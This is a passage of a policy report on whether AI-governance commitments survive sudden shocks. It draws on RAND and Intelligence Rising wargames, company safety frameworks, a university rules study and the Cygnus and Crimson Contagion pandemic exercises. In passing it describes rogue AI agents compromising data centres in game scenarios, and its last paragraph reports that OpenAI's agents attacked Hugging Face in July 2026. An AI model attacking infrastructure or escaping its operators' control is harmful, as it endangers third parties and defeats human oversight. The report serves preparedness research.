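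RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes from these games, and people then checked the result for accuracy and completeness. The themes are a reasonable guide to what players often raised. They are a weaker guide to whether displacement would be so fast, because the games' premise included an AGI crisis.

The seven societal-warfare games tested how a government would respond to an attack that was hard to recognise as one. Former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers again played the Principals Committee. In the scenario, China ran an influence campaign that exploited Americans' anger about AI job losses and worries about safety, then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

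The players struggled to tell protest from foreign influence and could not agree quickly enough on who was responsible or how to respond. They also concluded that hostile messages worked because recipients already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. A government can't build trust after such a campaign has started. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on these games therefore treats retraining and credible safety commitments by companies as matters of national security.

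State and local officials might face such a campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies. This communication gap is plausible, but every player had a federal role. A governor's staff might have raised different problems, such as whether the governor could deploy the National Guard before the federal government had decided who was behind the attacks.

A separate project used the same format with people closer to the decisions. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Serving officials know more about their own governments than former American officials do,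 and they can fix gaps the exercise reveals, such as a missing phone number or legal power, when they return to work.

### Agreements in *Intelligence Rising*

RAND's players mostly face a crisis as one committee. In *Intelligence Rising*, the role-play game that grew out of Avin's work, players compete to develop radically transformative AI. They represent governments and companies, such as the United States, China, Google, Microsoft, Baidu or Tencent, and gather researchers, data and computing power while they negotiate. The game is more useful than RAND's for studying agreements, because a player can gain by breaking a promise.

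*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. An expert in collecting people's judgements questioned the three senior facilitators about what they had seen, and the paper describes the recurring patterns they remembered.

Teams seldom cooperated unless a higher authority pressured them to. Governments usually had to secure their own companies' cooperation first, through public-private partnerships in the United States or nationalisation in China. American and Chinese companies then tended to side with their own governments, so an agreement to slow down had to hold between two national blocs.

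Such agreements did form, but several things put them under strain:

- Teams found it hard to establish trust, and deception was common even after they had agreed to slow progress and concentrate on safety.
- Companies stressed safety when they spoke to governments but often gave it low priority in private.
- Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events in the games. A team could in principle keep a promise to slow its own research while it stole a rival's results.
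- American elections disrupted long-term strategy, and a new president could undo earlier work on AI policy.

The most dangerous moment often came near the end of a game. Several teams tended to reach transformative AI at about the same time, but when one bloc fell behind, it often used military force to stop the other from deploying it. In some games, teams also used force earlier, mostly over Taiwan. The resulting disruption to chip supplies slowed AI development but didn't stop it, and made the situation less stable.

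The facilitators came to believe that a good outcome often requires an agreement that guarantees the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments. An agreement that only slows research leaves each side afraid that the other will finish first. A guarantee of autonomy gives the losing side less to lose, and so less reason to attack. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that such an agreement would be very hard to write and that researchers have studied the problem too little. They also say they have become more willing to accept China "winning" the race, particularly if the autonomy of Western states is secure.

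These patterns matter for the Ottawa recommendations, three of which depend on cooperation between rival powers. A promise by the United States and China to stop short of superintelligence would need a way to detect theft and secret research, and it would have to survive a change of president. Fathom reports that players in its own simulation of talks between the two countries found they couldn't negotiate abroad without a united position at home. They also found that the best time for diplomacy might be when the United States has a technological lead, because China would then have the most to gain from an agreement.

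The design of *Intelligence Rising* partly explains some of its findings. Its designers set up race-like conditions and wanted to make players more aware of catastrophic risks, so it is unsurprising that races developed. Players' deception of their partners is more informative, since they could have raced without lying. The facilitators also noticed that even American players had trouble switching from a president of one party to one of the other. Simulated elections may therefore be a poor guide to which commitments a real successor would cancel.

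### What each design can show

The Washington participants and RAND's players took nearly opposite views on stopping AI systems already in use. In Washington, proposals to pause deployed agents met the strongest resistance in the global discussions, because people preferred to deal with risks before deployment. In Robot Insurgency, players in every run wanted to shut deployed systems down and regretted that nobody had prepared a way to do it.

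The questions differed, since one concerned a review of the agents' effects and the other an attack that had killed people, but the contrast still illustrates what each format is good for. A discussion shows which measures people endorse when they can weigh the drawbacks calmly, while a game shows what they choose in an assigned role and under pressure, which may include a measure they would have voted against that morning. Running a game many times doesn't establish how far any of this applies to real officials.

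None of these exercises isolates the effect of speed. The Washington scenarios differ in more than speed, and the futures used in Ottawa and by CEPS differ in even more ways. RAND's players always face a sudden crisis, so nobody knows which of their difficulties would also have appeared in a slow one.

RAND could test this with its existing format. For example, players could judge a promise to isolate every compromised data centre within 48 hours of detection, using two versions of Robot Insurgency. The agents would compromise 200 data centres within a week in one version and the same 200 over a year in the other, with players knowing equally little about who is responsible in both. If the promise fails only in the faster version, the likely cause is that too many data centres need attention at once. If it fails in both, the government may lack the power to disconnect a private company's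 computers, in which case a faster response team would not help.

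## Which commitments tend to fail under sudden events, and why?

A commitment can work only if there is time to carry it out. Within the warning time, someone has to notice the danger and confirm it, someone has to decide to act, and someone has to do the work:

warning time ≥ detection time + decision time + implementation time

Suppose a telecoms regulator has promised to move emergency calls to a backup network if AI-assisted attacks make the main one unreliable. The move takes 14 months, with two to confirm that attacks are causing the faults, six to get the money from parliament and six to install the equipment. The regulator finishes four months early if it has 18 months of warning, but with only three weeks it is still studying the faults when the main network goes down.

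Parliament could authorise the spending in advance, so that the regulator can order the equipment as soon as it has confirmed the attacks. This would shorten only the decision time.

| Arrangement | Detection | Decision | Implementation | Total | 18 months' warning | Three weeks' warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original promise | 2 months | 6 months | 6 months | 14 months | Works | Fails |
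| Spending authorised in advance | 2 months | 1 day | 6 months | About 8 months | Works | Fails |
| Also constant monitoring and equipment already installed | 3 days | 1 day | 10 days | 14 days | Works | Works |

Authorising the spending in advance therefore helps only if the warning time is between about eight and 14 months. To cope with three weeks' warning, the regulator also has to monitor the network constantly and install the equipment beforehand, and it pays for both even if no attack comes.

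Nobody knows how much warning a future shock will give, but workshop participants can usually estimate the other three times. Their sum is a breakpoint, because the commitment fails in any scenario that gives less warning. The sum overestimates the time needed if the steps overlap, for example if the regulator orders equipment while parliament is still debating. Enough warning doesn't guarantee success either, since the backup network might be too small.

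Five kinds of commitment look especially likely to run out of time. This classification draws on document reviews, individual cases and arguments; nobody seems to have measured failure rates.

| Commitment | Why time runs out | What the claim rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a new law or consensus | The decision starts after the event | Argument, plus the history of one law |
| Has a vague, slow or disputed trigger | Nobody can confirm that the condition holds | Data on company documents, plus one company's experience |
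| Has no named decision-maker | People first have to work out who decides | Data on university and company documents |
| Depends on rivals' restraint | One rival's move releases the others | Data on changes to company policies; argument about shocks |
| Needs joint action without an agreed channel | Organisations wait for each other or get in each other's way | Mostly argument, by analogy with other fields |

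### New laws and fresh agreement

A government that promises to legislate once a danger appears will need time for drafting, consultation and votes. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance*. Few sudden shocks would give that much warning. However, three years is a poor estimate of decision time in a crisis, because the Act was ordinary legislation on a new subject and parliaments can move much faster in an emergency. An international agreement may take longer still, because every government whose consent is needed can delay it.

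Governments could address this by passing the law now and leaving its powers dormant until a trigger activates them, but they have seldom done this before a crisis, as some of Partnership on AI's participants objected in Washington. The Centre for Future Generations also warns that premature rules could lock institutions into a path that doesn't match how AI develops. For example, a dormant power to disconnect data centres would do little against a harmful model that people run on their own computers.

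Dormant powers also let a minister act before anyone has debated the case. Parliament can limit the risk by making each use of the power lapse after, say, 30 days unless it votes to continue. Because the vote comes after the minister acts, it doesn't delay the response, but this safeguard is weak when the action can't be undone.

### Triggers that nobody can confirm in time

Many AI companies have published safety frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and these rely heavily on if-then commitments. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), if a model could meaningfully help novices create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer would add stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises Holden Karnofsky's argument that such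 commitments let people prepare for a danger without agreeing on whether it is imminent. But they still have to agree later that the condition has been met.

The wording companies have chosen may make it difficult to tell when a threshold has been crossed. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less for quantitative risk thresholds, and a typical framework referred to "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much that is. Google DeepMind's thresholds became less precise between two versions of its framework. The earlier version defined one threshold partly by AI research speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", from its 2020–2024 rate, but the next version refers only to "historical rates". The scores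 are the reviewers' judgements of published text, and a company may use sharper thresholds internally.

A precise trigger can still be too slow. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement includes making a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. Evaluators could confirm this, but only once those months had passed, so the trigger would be useless with three weeks of warning.

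Anthropic describes a similar delay in measuring biological risk. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic gave this account while explaining a revision of its commitments, so it had a reason to stress the difficulty, but slow laboratory work is a problem for any developer.

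One repair is to decide beforehand who bears the burden of proof. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 either that a new model had set off an early warning or that they couldn't rule out further tests showing it had crossed a threshold. A company can promise to add its safeguards at that point and remove them if later tests show that the model is harmless. This leads to more false alarms. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax the standard, while missed alarms let harm build up undetected.

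Waiting to confirm a warning reduces false alarms but delays the response. Suppose a team checks an indicator every week, and harmless fluctuations push it over the threshold in 2% of weeks. The team will raise about one false alarm a year. If it waits for two bad weeks in a row, it will raise one about every 50 years, provided that the fluctuations are independent. But if the indicator gives only three weeks' warning, the extra week of waiting takes up a third of that time.

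People can also game a trigger once they know what it is. If a levy on employers starts when AI-related layoffs pass a certain number, employers can give other reasons for their layoffs. A trigger based on total employment is harder to manipulate, but it would also fire in an ordinary recession.

### Nobody with the authority to decide

Commitments that don't say who must act, such as "Unsafe systems will be suspended," tend to fail in a sudden crisis. When change is gradual, staff can pass a difficult case up the hierarchy until someone accepts it. In a crisis, looking for that person takes up time needed for the response.

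*Stress-testing university AI governance* (August 2026) provides the most detailed data on this problem, covering 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia. It follows five activities through three steps. In augmentation, a person keeps substantive control of the work. In delegation, the AI system carries out a limited task while a person sets the goals and reviews the output. In autonomous substitution, the system has standing authority or acts in several settings with little review at the time. One sequence starts with AI help during a lecture, continues with an AI system attending class for a student, and ends with an AI system representing the student in an appeal. The five activities and three steps produce 15 scenarios, which give 75 cases across the five universities.

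For each case, the researcher scored the documents from 0 to 3 on six questions:

- Do they recognise the activity?
- Do they name someone to decide and give that person criteria?
- Are they consistent with one another?
- Can an affected person follow a procedure?
- Do they protect the rights at stake?
- Can the university detect change and revise its rules?

The researcher didn't add up the scores, because excellent safeguards are of little use if nobody can make the decision. A case failed outright if the documents scored 0 for recognition, procedure or a critical safeguard, or no more than 1 for authority. The breakpoint for an activity at a given university is the first step with such a failure.

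| Step | Clear rule | Named authority decides by stated criteria | No complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 2 | 14 | 9 |
| Delegation | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| Autonomous substitution | 0 | 0 | 25 |

The documents gave a usable answer in 16 of the 25 augmentation cases, four of the delegation cases and none of the autonomous-system cases. No two current rules directly contradicted each other. All 50 outright failures involved authority. In each one, the documents named a responsible role but lacked adequate criteria or a process for deciding. A student told to "consult the faculty", for example, would not know how the faculty would decide or where to appeal.

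Existing rules worked best within a single course. Every university had someone who could decide whether an AI system should remember a student's work in one course, but no university had a complete answer once the system combined data from several courses.

Rules can sometimes handle cases more extreme than their breakpoint. Two of the five universities failed on AI-assisted drafting of assignments, but four had a clear rule on having AI produce the assignment. At least one of the two therefore had a clearer rule for the more extreme case, probably because existing misconduct rules covered it. A tester who stops at the first failure would miss the clearer rule.

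The scoring also exaggerates how much authority stands out. A score of 1 counted as a failure for authority but not for recognition, procedure or safeguards. If authority had also failed only at 0, no case would have failed on authority, and 30 of the 50 cases would have had no outright failure, though they would still have lacked a complete answer. Authority also had a higher average score than procedure, safeguards or recognition. It is safer to conclude that the path from a problem to a decision was incomplete, and that vague authority was one common gap.

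One researcher wrote the scenarios, scored the cases and checked the results, and no second person repeated the scoring. The study also varied how much the AI system does but not how quickly it arrives. A university with three years' notice could rewrite its rules, but if autonomous agents became common mid-term, it would have to use its existing rules or improvise. The study can't show how well staff would improvise.

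Companies' frameworks look better on this point. Stelling and colleagues gave ten of the 12 frameworks scores of at least 50% for explaining how the company decides whether to develop or deploy a model. It is less clear who can overrule the decision, and the wording often leaves the company free to do nothing. In February 2025 xAI committed to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain situations, but its August version reads "we may notify". Someone now has to decide whether to notify them, which adds time.

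The owner of such a commitment can repair it by naming a role and a deputy, giving them criteria and a procedure, and providing a route for review. The university study suggests that some institutions may need a cross-departmental forum. If the forum meets monthly, however, the warning time could run out before its first discussion. A single officer can act the same day but is more likely to make a mistake, and may come under heavy pressure to do nothing. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites an argument by Schuett that pausing development costs so much that companies have strong incentives to comply only superficially. A reasonable compromise is to let one officer order a short suspension and have the forum review it within days.

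### Promises that depend on rivals

A company that delays a dangerous product while its competitors go ahead loses business and may not make the world much safer. It may therefore promise to hold back only as long as its rivals do.

Suppose three companies each promise to withhold a certain kind of AI model unless a rival releases one. If one company releases its model, the other two are free to follow. All three promises then lapse within a day, even though at most one company has broken its promise. A false rumour of a release could have the same effect if the companies can't check it quickly.

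Several real policies have moved towards this kind of condition. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, arguing mainly that catastrophic risk depends on all the leading developers and that the company would fall behind if it slowed down. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

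Even before the replacement, Anthropic had reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones. Stelling and colleagues found a similar clause in OpenAI's framework, and the newer version of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors already create. The researchers warn that such clauses could lead the whole industry to lower its standards.

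The changes in wording are documented, but none of these sources links them to a sudden event. The claim that a shock would make companies use their escape clauses is an inference. It is more plausible because teams in the *Intelligence Rising* games often deceived each other after agreeing to slow down.

Laboratory experiments suggest another reason such promises are fragile. Mengesha cites games about climate change in which players contribute money to avert a shared catastrophe. When players don't know how much money is needed, contributions collapse, even among people who would prefer to cooperate. AI developers face comparable uncertainty about which capability is too dangerous, although they are companies with much more at stake than the players.

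One fix is to split the promise in two. A company could commit to a minimum that applies whatever its rivals do, such as protecting its models from theft, and make only the more burdensome restraints conditional. The higher the minimum, the further the company may fall behind a rival that promises nothing.

The conditional part also needs a quick and trustworthy way to check what rivals are doing. Satellites can find large data centres, but the Centre for Future Generations points out that they can't reveal what software runs inside. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes how the project's writers ran into this problem in 2025 while drafting a scenario about how the US government should act. They wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development, then realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much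 of which didn't exist. Their draft had left out what could be years of implementation time, which matters for the timing condition, so they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop the technology. Such a programme needs early funding, and the inspections would expose commercial and military secrets.

### Joint action without an agreed channel

Organisations can each have a good plan and still fail together. For example, a cloud provider might plan to shut down any servers that a rogue AI agent has entered, while a hospital plans to move its patient records to the same provider if its own systems fail. If an agent attacked both, the provider could shut down the servers the hospital needed. Each organisation could test its own plan every year without discovering this conflict.

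Mengesha argues that AI companies' safety policies leave this kind of problem largely unaddressed. The policies concentrate on preventing harm inside one company. They provide no shared vocabulary for a failure that spreads from one field to another and no agreed way to escalate it. No company knows what the others would do once their own triggers fired. Companies might therefore have their first serious conversation about such a failure during the crisis. RAND's players had the same difficulty when they needed companies' help to shut down infected systems.

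Mengesha's case is an argument from other fields and does not include a test of how companies coordinate. It draws on three existing arrangements:

- In the United States, a designated agency for each infrastructure sector brings owners and operators together through permanent channels.
- The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain health threats within a set time.
- The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so people don't have to agree on terms during one.

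These arrangements developed over decades, and AI incidents are harder to classify than nuclear ones. Mengesha also acknowledges that countries' capacity to carry out the health regulations lags behind their formal commitments, so an official channel may not work in practice. In the review by Stelling and colleagues, which looked only at documents, seven of the 12 frameworks scored 25% or less for commitments to share information with other companies and governments.

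Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry as a remedy. A public authority would keep a collection of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would file their planned response to each. Each filing would specify the threshold for action, the action itself and the resources set aside for it. The authority would compare the filings for gaps and overlaps and run regular tabletop exercises. In the invented example, it could see that the hospital was relying on servers that the cloud provider planned to shut down.

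A filing is easy to write and may promise resources that an organisation doesn't have. Mengesha therefore suggests that organisations put up a bond, which they would forfeit if they failed to act when their declared trigger was met. The bond makes the promise more credible but gives the organisation a reason to choose a trigger that will almost never be met. Filings could also reveal weaknesses to an attacker, so Mengesha would restrict access to them. Other possible faults are a poor choice of scenarios, false confidence in plans that nobody has practised, and pressure from companies to leave out awkward scenarios. Even so, Mengesha expects partial participation to help, since two organisations that know each other's plans are better prepared than two that don't.

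### Writing the scenario in which a policy succeeds

Planners can look for these weaknesses before a workshop using a method the AI Futures Project calls scenario scrutiny. A proposal's author writes a plausible story in which the proposal improves the world, asking at each point what happens next and whether everyone is acting on their incentives. If the author can't write such a story without contrivance, the proposal probably has a serious fault. Unlike scenario planning, the method is meant to check and strengthen a single plan.

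The project lists six weaknesses that the method can expose, all of which could affect a promise about a sudden event:

| Weakness | The project's example |
|---|---|
| An appeal to values with no content | "Democratic, multinational development" of human-level AI, with no account of what this means in practice |
| A bad analogy | Retraining workers as in past technological change, although AI might soon do the new jobs as well |
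| Unexamined consequences | A plan to beat China to human-level AI, with no plan for the year after |
| Optimistic assumptions about incentives | An international agreement that countries have no reason to keep |
| Inconsistency | A pause agreement that comes before the technology to verify it |
| Missing the main problem | Legal liability for AI developers in a race where slowing down means losing |

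The liability example best shows why timing matters. A company doesn't know whether it can trust its most advanced system, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. The company has to choose between risking loss of control and giving up its lead. A liability law might have prevented some risky products earlier, but the project doubts that it would decide the outcome at this point. One likely reason is that courts take far longer than two months to award damages. The project accepts that the law could still be worthwhile as part of a larger plan, or in a future where misuse is the main danger.

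A commitment should at least succeed in a written scenario, but this is a minimum requirement because the writer controls what everyone does. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Lawfare that its own policy scenario assumes the government follows the project's recommendations. Such a scenario can show whether a policy would work once a government had adopted it, but not how long adoption would take. Anyone using the method on a commitment should therefore date every decision and explain why the decision-maker would agree by then.

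The AI Futures Project also admits that its examples are oversimplified, that a detailed story can give its author too much confidence, and that readers may argue about minor details. It worries most that writers will become attached to one future and neglect others in which the policy fails. The project supports the method only with its reasoning and its experience with the pause agreement, and reports no comparison between proposals that went through scenario scrutiny and proposals that didn't.

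### Commitments that gain from a shock

The timing condition treats decision time as fixed, but a crisis can shorten it dramatically. A minister who couldn't get a hearing for an AI safety bill in January may have all-party support in February if an AI system disables the country's ports in between. Political scientists call such an incident a focusing event. Mengesha notes that many researchers expect governments not to accept strict and costly measures until there have been harmful incidents or near misses. The Centre for Future Generations suggests that meaningful international cooperation may become feasible only after incidents serious enough to force political leaders to act.

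This is also an argument, and it supports some commitments much more than others. In the telecoms example, suppose the first attacks alarm parliament into approving the money in two weeks instead of six months. Detection and implementation still take eight months together, so the emergency network arrives far too late for a shock with three weeks of warning, though it would be ready for a second attack a year later. Faster approval helps a commitment to pay compensation even more, because victims still need the money months after the event.

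Gradual change may never produce a moment when new powers are clearly needed, so a promise to seek them "when necessary" can stay unfulfilled for a decade. That promise may be more likely to be kept in the sudden scenario.

Relying on a crisis means people have to suffer the first event, which might be too severe for anyone to learn from in time. Mengesha considers waiting for one an unacceptable strategy for this reason. Politicians in a hurry may also legislate against the last attack or adopt whichever proposal is already finished. A government that can't pass a law now can at least draft it, work out its cost and agree on who would run the scheme. The draft may go out of date, and it has no legal force until parliament passes it, but it saves months of work once there are enough votes.

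## Do real crises break the same commitments?

Pandemic planning provides the best comparison between exercises and a real crisis. The United Kingdom and the United States both rehearsed an influenza pandemic in the few years before COVID-19, and official bodies in both countries later examined what had gone wrong. There is much less evidence of this kind for AI.

### Exercise Cygnus

Exercise Cygnus ran for three days in October 2016. More than 950 people took part, including officials from 13 government departments, health service staff and members of eight local resilience forums, the partnerships that plan for emergencies in each area. They worked through four simulated meetings of COBR, the UK government's crisis centre. The scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths.

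The exercise produced 22 detailed lessons. Hallett (2024) reports in *Module 1 report*, the first from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry she chairs, that participants found hospitals, social care and the services that handle deaths couldn't expand quickly enough. Officials relied on their memories of the mild 2009 swine flu pandemic instead of consulting their plans. Some plans also depended on each other. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, which would have needed a great deal of support to take them. Overall, the exercise showed that the country's plans and capability were insufficient for a severe pandemic.

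A committee of ministers discussed pandemic flu in February 2017 without mentioning that overall finding. It did ask officials to consider keeping non-essential workers at home, planning for several kinds of pandemic, and using more radical ways to control transmission. The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, set up the following month to act on Cygnus, left all three out of its work plan.

The board missed its early 2018 deadline. In 2018 and 2019 the government moved staff to Operation Yellowhammer, its preparation for leaving the European Union without a deal, and the board went a year without meeting. The committee of ministers never met again. By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. Officials had drafted an emergency bill and done some of the work on excess deaths, but had not finished the plans to expand health and social care or updated the 2011 pandemic strategy.

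Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the Inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him. A minister who asks whether anyone is dealing with a weakness can get a truthful "yes" while very little happens. Asking how many extra patients social care could take that month would have been more useful.

Former ministers argued that Yellowhammer also helped, because it gave the government about 15,000 extra staff, larger stocks of critical medicines and a better understanding of supply chains. Hallett accepts that there were benefits, but she doesn't think Yellowhammer fully explains the delay, since the board was already behind schedule. At least 32 other emergencies had drawn staff away from planned work since 2009. A commitment to fix something within two years therefore needs staff who won't be moved to the next emergency.

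### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) held its exercise from 13 to 16 August 2019, after two tabletop exercises and a seminar earlier that year. Twelve states took part, along with 87 hospitals, 19 federal bodies, 15 tribal nations and pueblos, and 74 local health departments or regional coalitions. More than 35 operations centres opened for the exercise, so officials practised sending requests and reports instead of only discussing them.

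In the scenario, tourists carry a new strain of bird flu out of China, and doctors first detect it in the United States in Chicago. Play begins 47 days later. Forecasters expect 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) lists more than 30 findings, some of them favourable. Several concern commitments that the government could not have kept:

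- **Leadership:** Plans named HHS as the lead agency, but it had no way to give tasks to other departments. Participants were unsure whether HHS or the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) was in charge, and both sent briefings to the White House.
- **Money:** HHS lacked the funds for a severe pandemic. It would have to ask Congress, and the money could take two months or more to arrive.
- **Supplies:** The country couldn't make enough masks, syringes, vaccines or drugs, and imports wouldn't fill the gap because other countries would want the same goods.
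- **Information:** HHS and FEMA used computer systems that didn't connect, so staff copied requests from one to the other by hand.

Much of this happened again in 2020. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Historically Unprepared* (2022) describes how leadership passed from HHS to the vice president on 26 February and then to FEMA on 19 March, about seven weeks after HHS began leading a White House task force. FEMA (2021) reported that the two agencies' separate computer systems had again kept them from sharing a single picture of events.

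HHS's two emergency funds were also nearly empty in January 2020, and one had received no new money since 1999. The administration asked Congress for more on 24 February, almost five weeks after the first confirmed US case. It said in the request that a lack of resources had not held any agency back, but many federal officials told the Senate committee's investigators the opposite. The investigators worked for the committee's Democratic majority and were judging a Republican administration, so their criticism of individual decisions warrants more caution than their dates and figures.

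The government signed its first large contracts for protective equipment on 21 March. Suppliers delivered less than 2% of the 598 million respirator masks on order during May. HHS had concluded from the exercise that a severe pandemic would require a strategy for allocating scarce supplies. The national stockpile distributed its protective equipment by population instead of need. New Jersey received less than 5% of the respirators it requested during a surge in cases, while North Dakota, which had requested nothing, received more than 73,000.

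HuffPost, summarising a New York Times investigation, says the administration did little about many of the exercise's lessons. But only 43 days passed between HHS's covering message to the report, dated 9 December 2019, and the first confirmed US case. That was too little time to build a mask factory, but HHS and FEMA could have agreed on who would brief the White House.

Some of the weaknesses were also much older than the exercise. The Press Herald reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had made 115 recommendations since the 2007 fiscal year on how HHS leads and coordinates public health emergencies. HHS had implemented 33 of them. The auditors first recommended in 2007 that HHS and the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, run rigorous joint exercises.

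### Where the exercise was too pessimistic

Participants in Crimson Contagion were unsure whether the president could use the Stafford Act, the main US disaster law, for a disease outbreak. HHS thought a nationwide emergency declaration unlikely and expected the president to decide state by state. On 13 March 2020, the president declared a nationwide emergency under the Act. According to Lindsay and Painter in *FEMA's Role in the COVID-19 Federal Pandemic Response*, this was the first nationwide declaration a president had made without requests from the states. The first major disaster declaration for an infectious disease soon followed, and within weeks every state and territory had one.

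The legal doubt was real in August 2019, but it mattered less once the president wanted to act. A test that checks only whether existing rules clearly allow an action will underestimate what governments can do in an emergency. FEMA's *Initial Assessment Report Key Findings and Recommendations* states that the agency used existing policies and structures in "non-typical ways" and concludes that this worked. However, the agency was assessing itself, and the declaration came 52 days after the first confirmed case, so improvising still took time.

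Remote working also went better than the exercise suggested. State and federal participants had reported problems with it in 2019, but in 2020 FEMA moved the whole agency to remote work and its employees reported high productivity. Earlier spending on mobile equipment helped. The productivity reports were self-assessments, and other agencies may have had more trouble.

### Missed, left undone or planned for a different threat

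A commitment can fail in a crisis because nobody noticed the weakness, because people noticed it but didn't fix it, or because the plan suited a different kind of event. The pandemic provides examples of each.

| Weakness | Before COVID-19 | In the pandemic | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK hospitals and social care couldn't expand | Cygnus identified it in 2016 | Plans to expand them were incomplete | Found and left |
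| The UK had no plan for quarantining large numbers of people | An exercise in 2016 asked for one | The government had to make policy during the emergency | Found and left |
| US leadership was unclear | Crimson Contagion identified it in 2019 | The lead changed twice in about seven weeks | Found and left |
| Vulnerable people in the UK needed specific help | Experts found no mention of their needs in 12 exercises | Many lacked adequate protection | Missed |
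| The first US test kits didn't work | Absent from Crimson Contagion's key findings | The US disease control agency had tested fewer than 1,200 people by the end of February | Missed |
| The UK couldn't trace and test a mass outbreak of a new disease | Plans covered influenza, or small outbreaks of other diseases | The government built a system from scratch | Different threat |

The quarantine case is the clearest example of a weakness that people found but did not fix. Exercise Alice, in February 2016, simulated an outbreak in England of MERS, a deadly disease caused by another coronavirus. The simulated outbreak began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. Participants discussed South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during a MERS outbreak the year before. They agreed on 12 actions, including a briefing on South Korea's experience and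 a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and nobody completed the briefing or the comparison.

Local authorities might have taken up the problem themselves if they had known about it. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, first heard of Exercise Alice through the Inquiry in autumn 2022. The association obtained the Cygnus report only after another organisation went to court in 2020. Its chief executive told the Inquiry that knowing how important quarantine might be would have changed local planning.

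Both governments missed some weaknesses because of when their scenarios began. Cygnus started in the seventh week of its pandemic, and Crimson Contagion started on day 47, also in the seventh week. By then a virus has spread widely, so participants could practise coping with it but not stopping it. In the real pandemic, the United States took 55 days from its first confirmed case to its first attempt to slow the virus nationwide. Crimson Contagion therefore skipped most of the period in which the real government was slowest. A workshop on an AI incident that opens with the attack already confirmed would have the same fault.

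Planning for a different threat did the most damage where a plan depended on the biology of influenza. In Crimson Contagion, doctors had an effective antiviral drug and a stockpiled vaccine that could serve as a first dose, but they had neither when COVID-19 arrived. British planners had prepared either for an influenza pandemic, in which they didn't expect to stop transmission, or for a few hundred cases of a more dangerous disease. Hallett found that nobody had compared the Alice and Cygnus exercises and asked how the country might slow a new disease that was both dangerous and widespread.

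Yet an influenza exercise found faults in leadership, funding and supplies that recurred during COVID-19. Who decides and who pays depend little on the virus. Organisers who can't predict the next shock may therefore learn more from testing these arrangements than from testing technical measures designed for one hazard. This evidence comes mainly from one exercise and one pandemic, and influenza and COVID-19 are fairly similar emergencies, so the findings might apply less well to a cyber-attack.

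The categories can also overlap. One of the 12 actions from Alice was to develop a test for MERS and plan how to expand testing, so at least some officials had seen part of the testing problem. But the agency responsible never intended to test a large share of the population. Doing everything Alice recommended for a "large-scale" outbreak of 50 cases might still have left the country with far too little testing capacity.

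Scotland's experience suggests that following up every recommendation would not have been enough. It had completed 14 of its 22 recommendations from Cygnus when the pandemic struck, but it too had no contact-tracing system that could expand quickly, which Cygnus had not rehearsed.

Hallett concluded that the governments of the UK had failed their citizens and that exercises had become "an end in themselves". She recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, covering every stage from the first outbreak to later waves. She said the governments should publish a report within three months of any civil emergency exercise, and an action plan naming who will do what within six months. She also wants outside experts to challenge the design of exercises, which should help catch missed weaknesses and plans that fit only one threat.

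The UK Government (2025) issued progress updates on these recommendations in June and marked a related one, on regular reports to the legislatures, as closed. Closure may mean only that a procedure now exists, and Cygnus had also led to a board, a work plan and deadlines.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training and later shelved a planned release. These decisions show that a leading developer can slow down after a shock, but whether OpenAI was also keeping a commitment depends on what it had promised before July.

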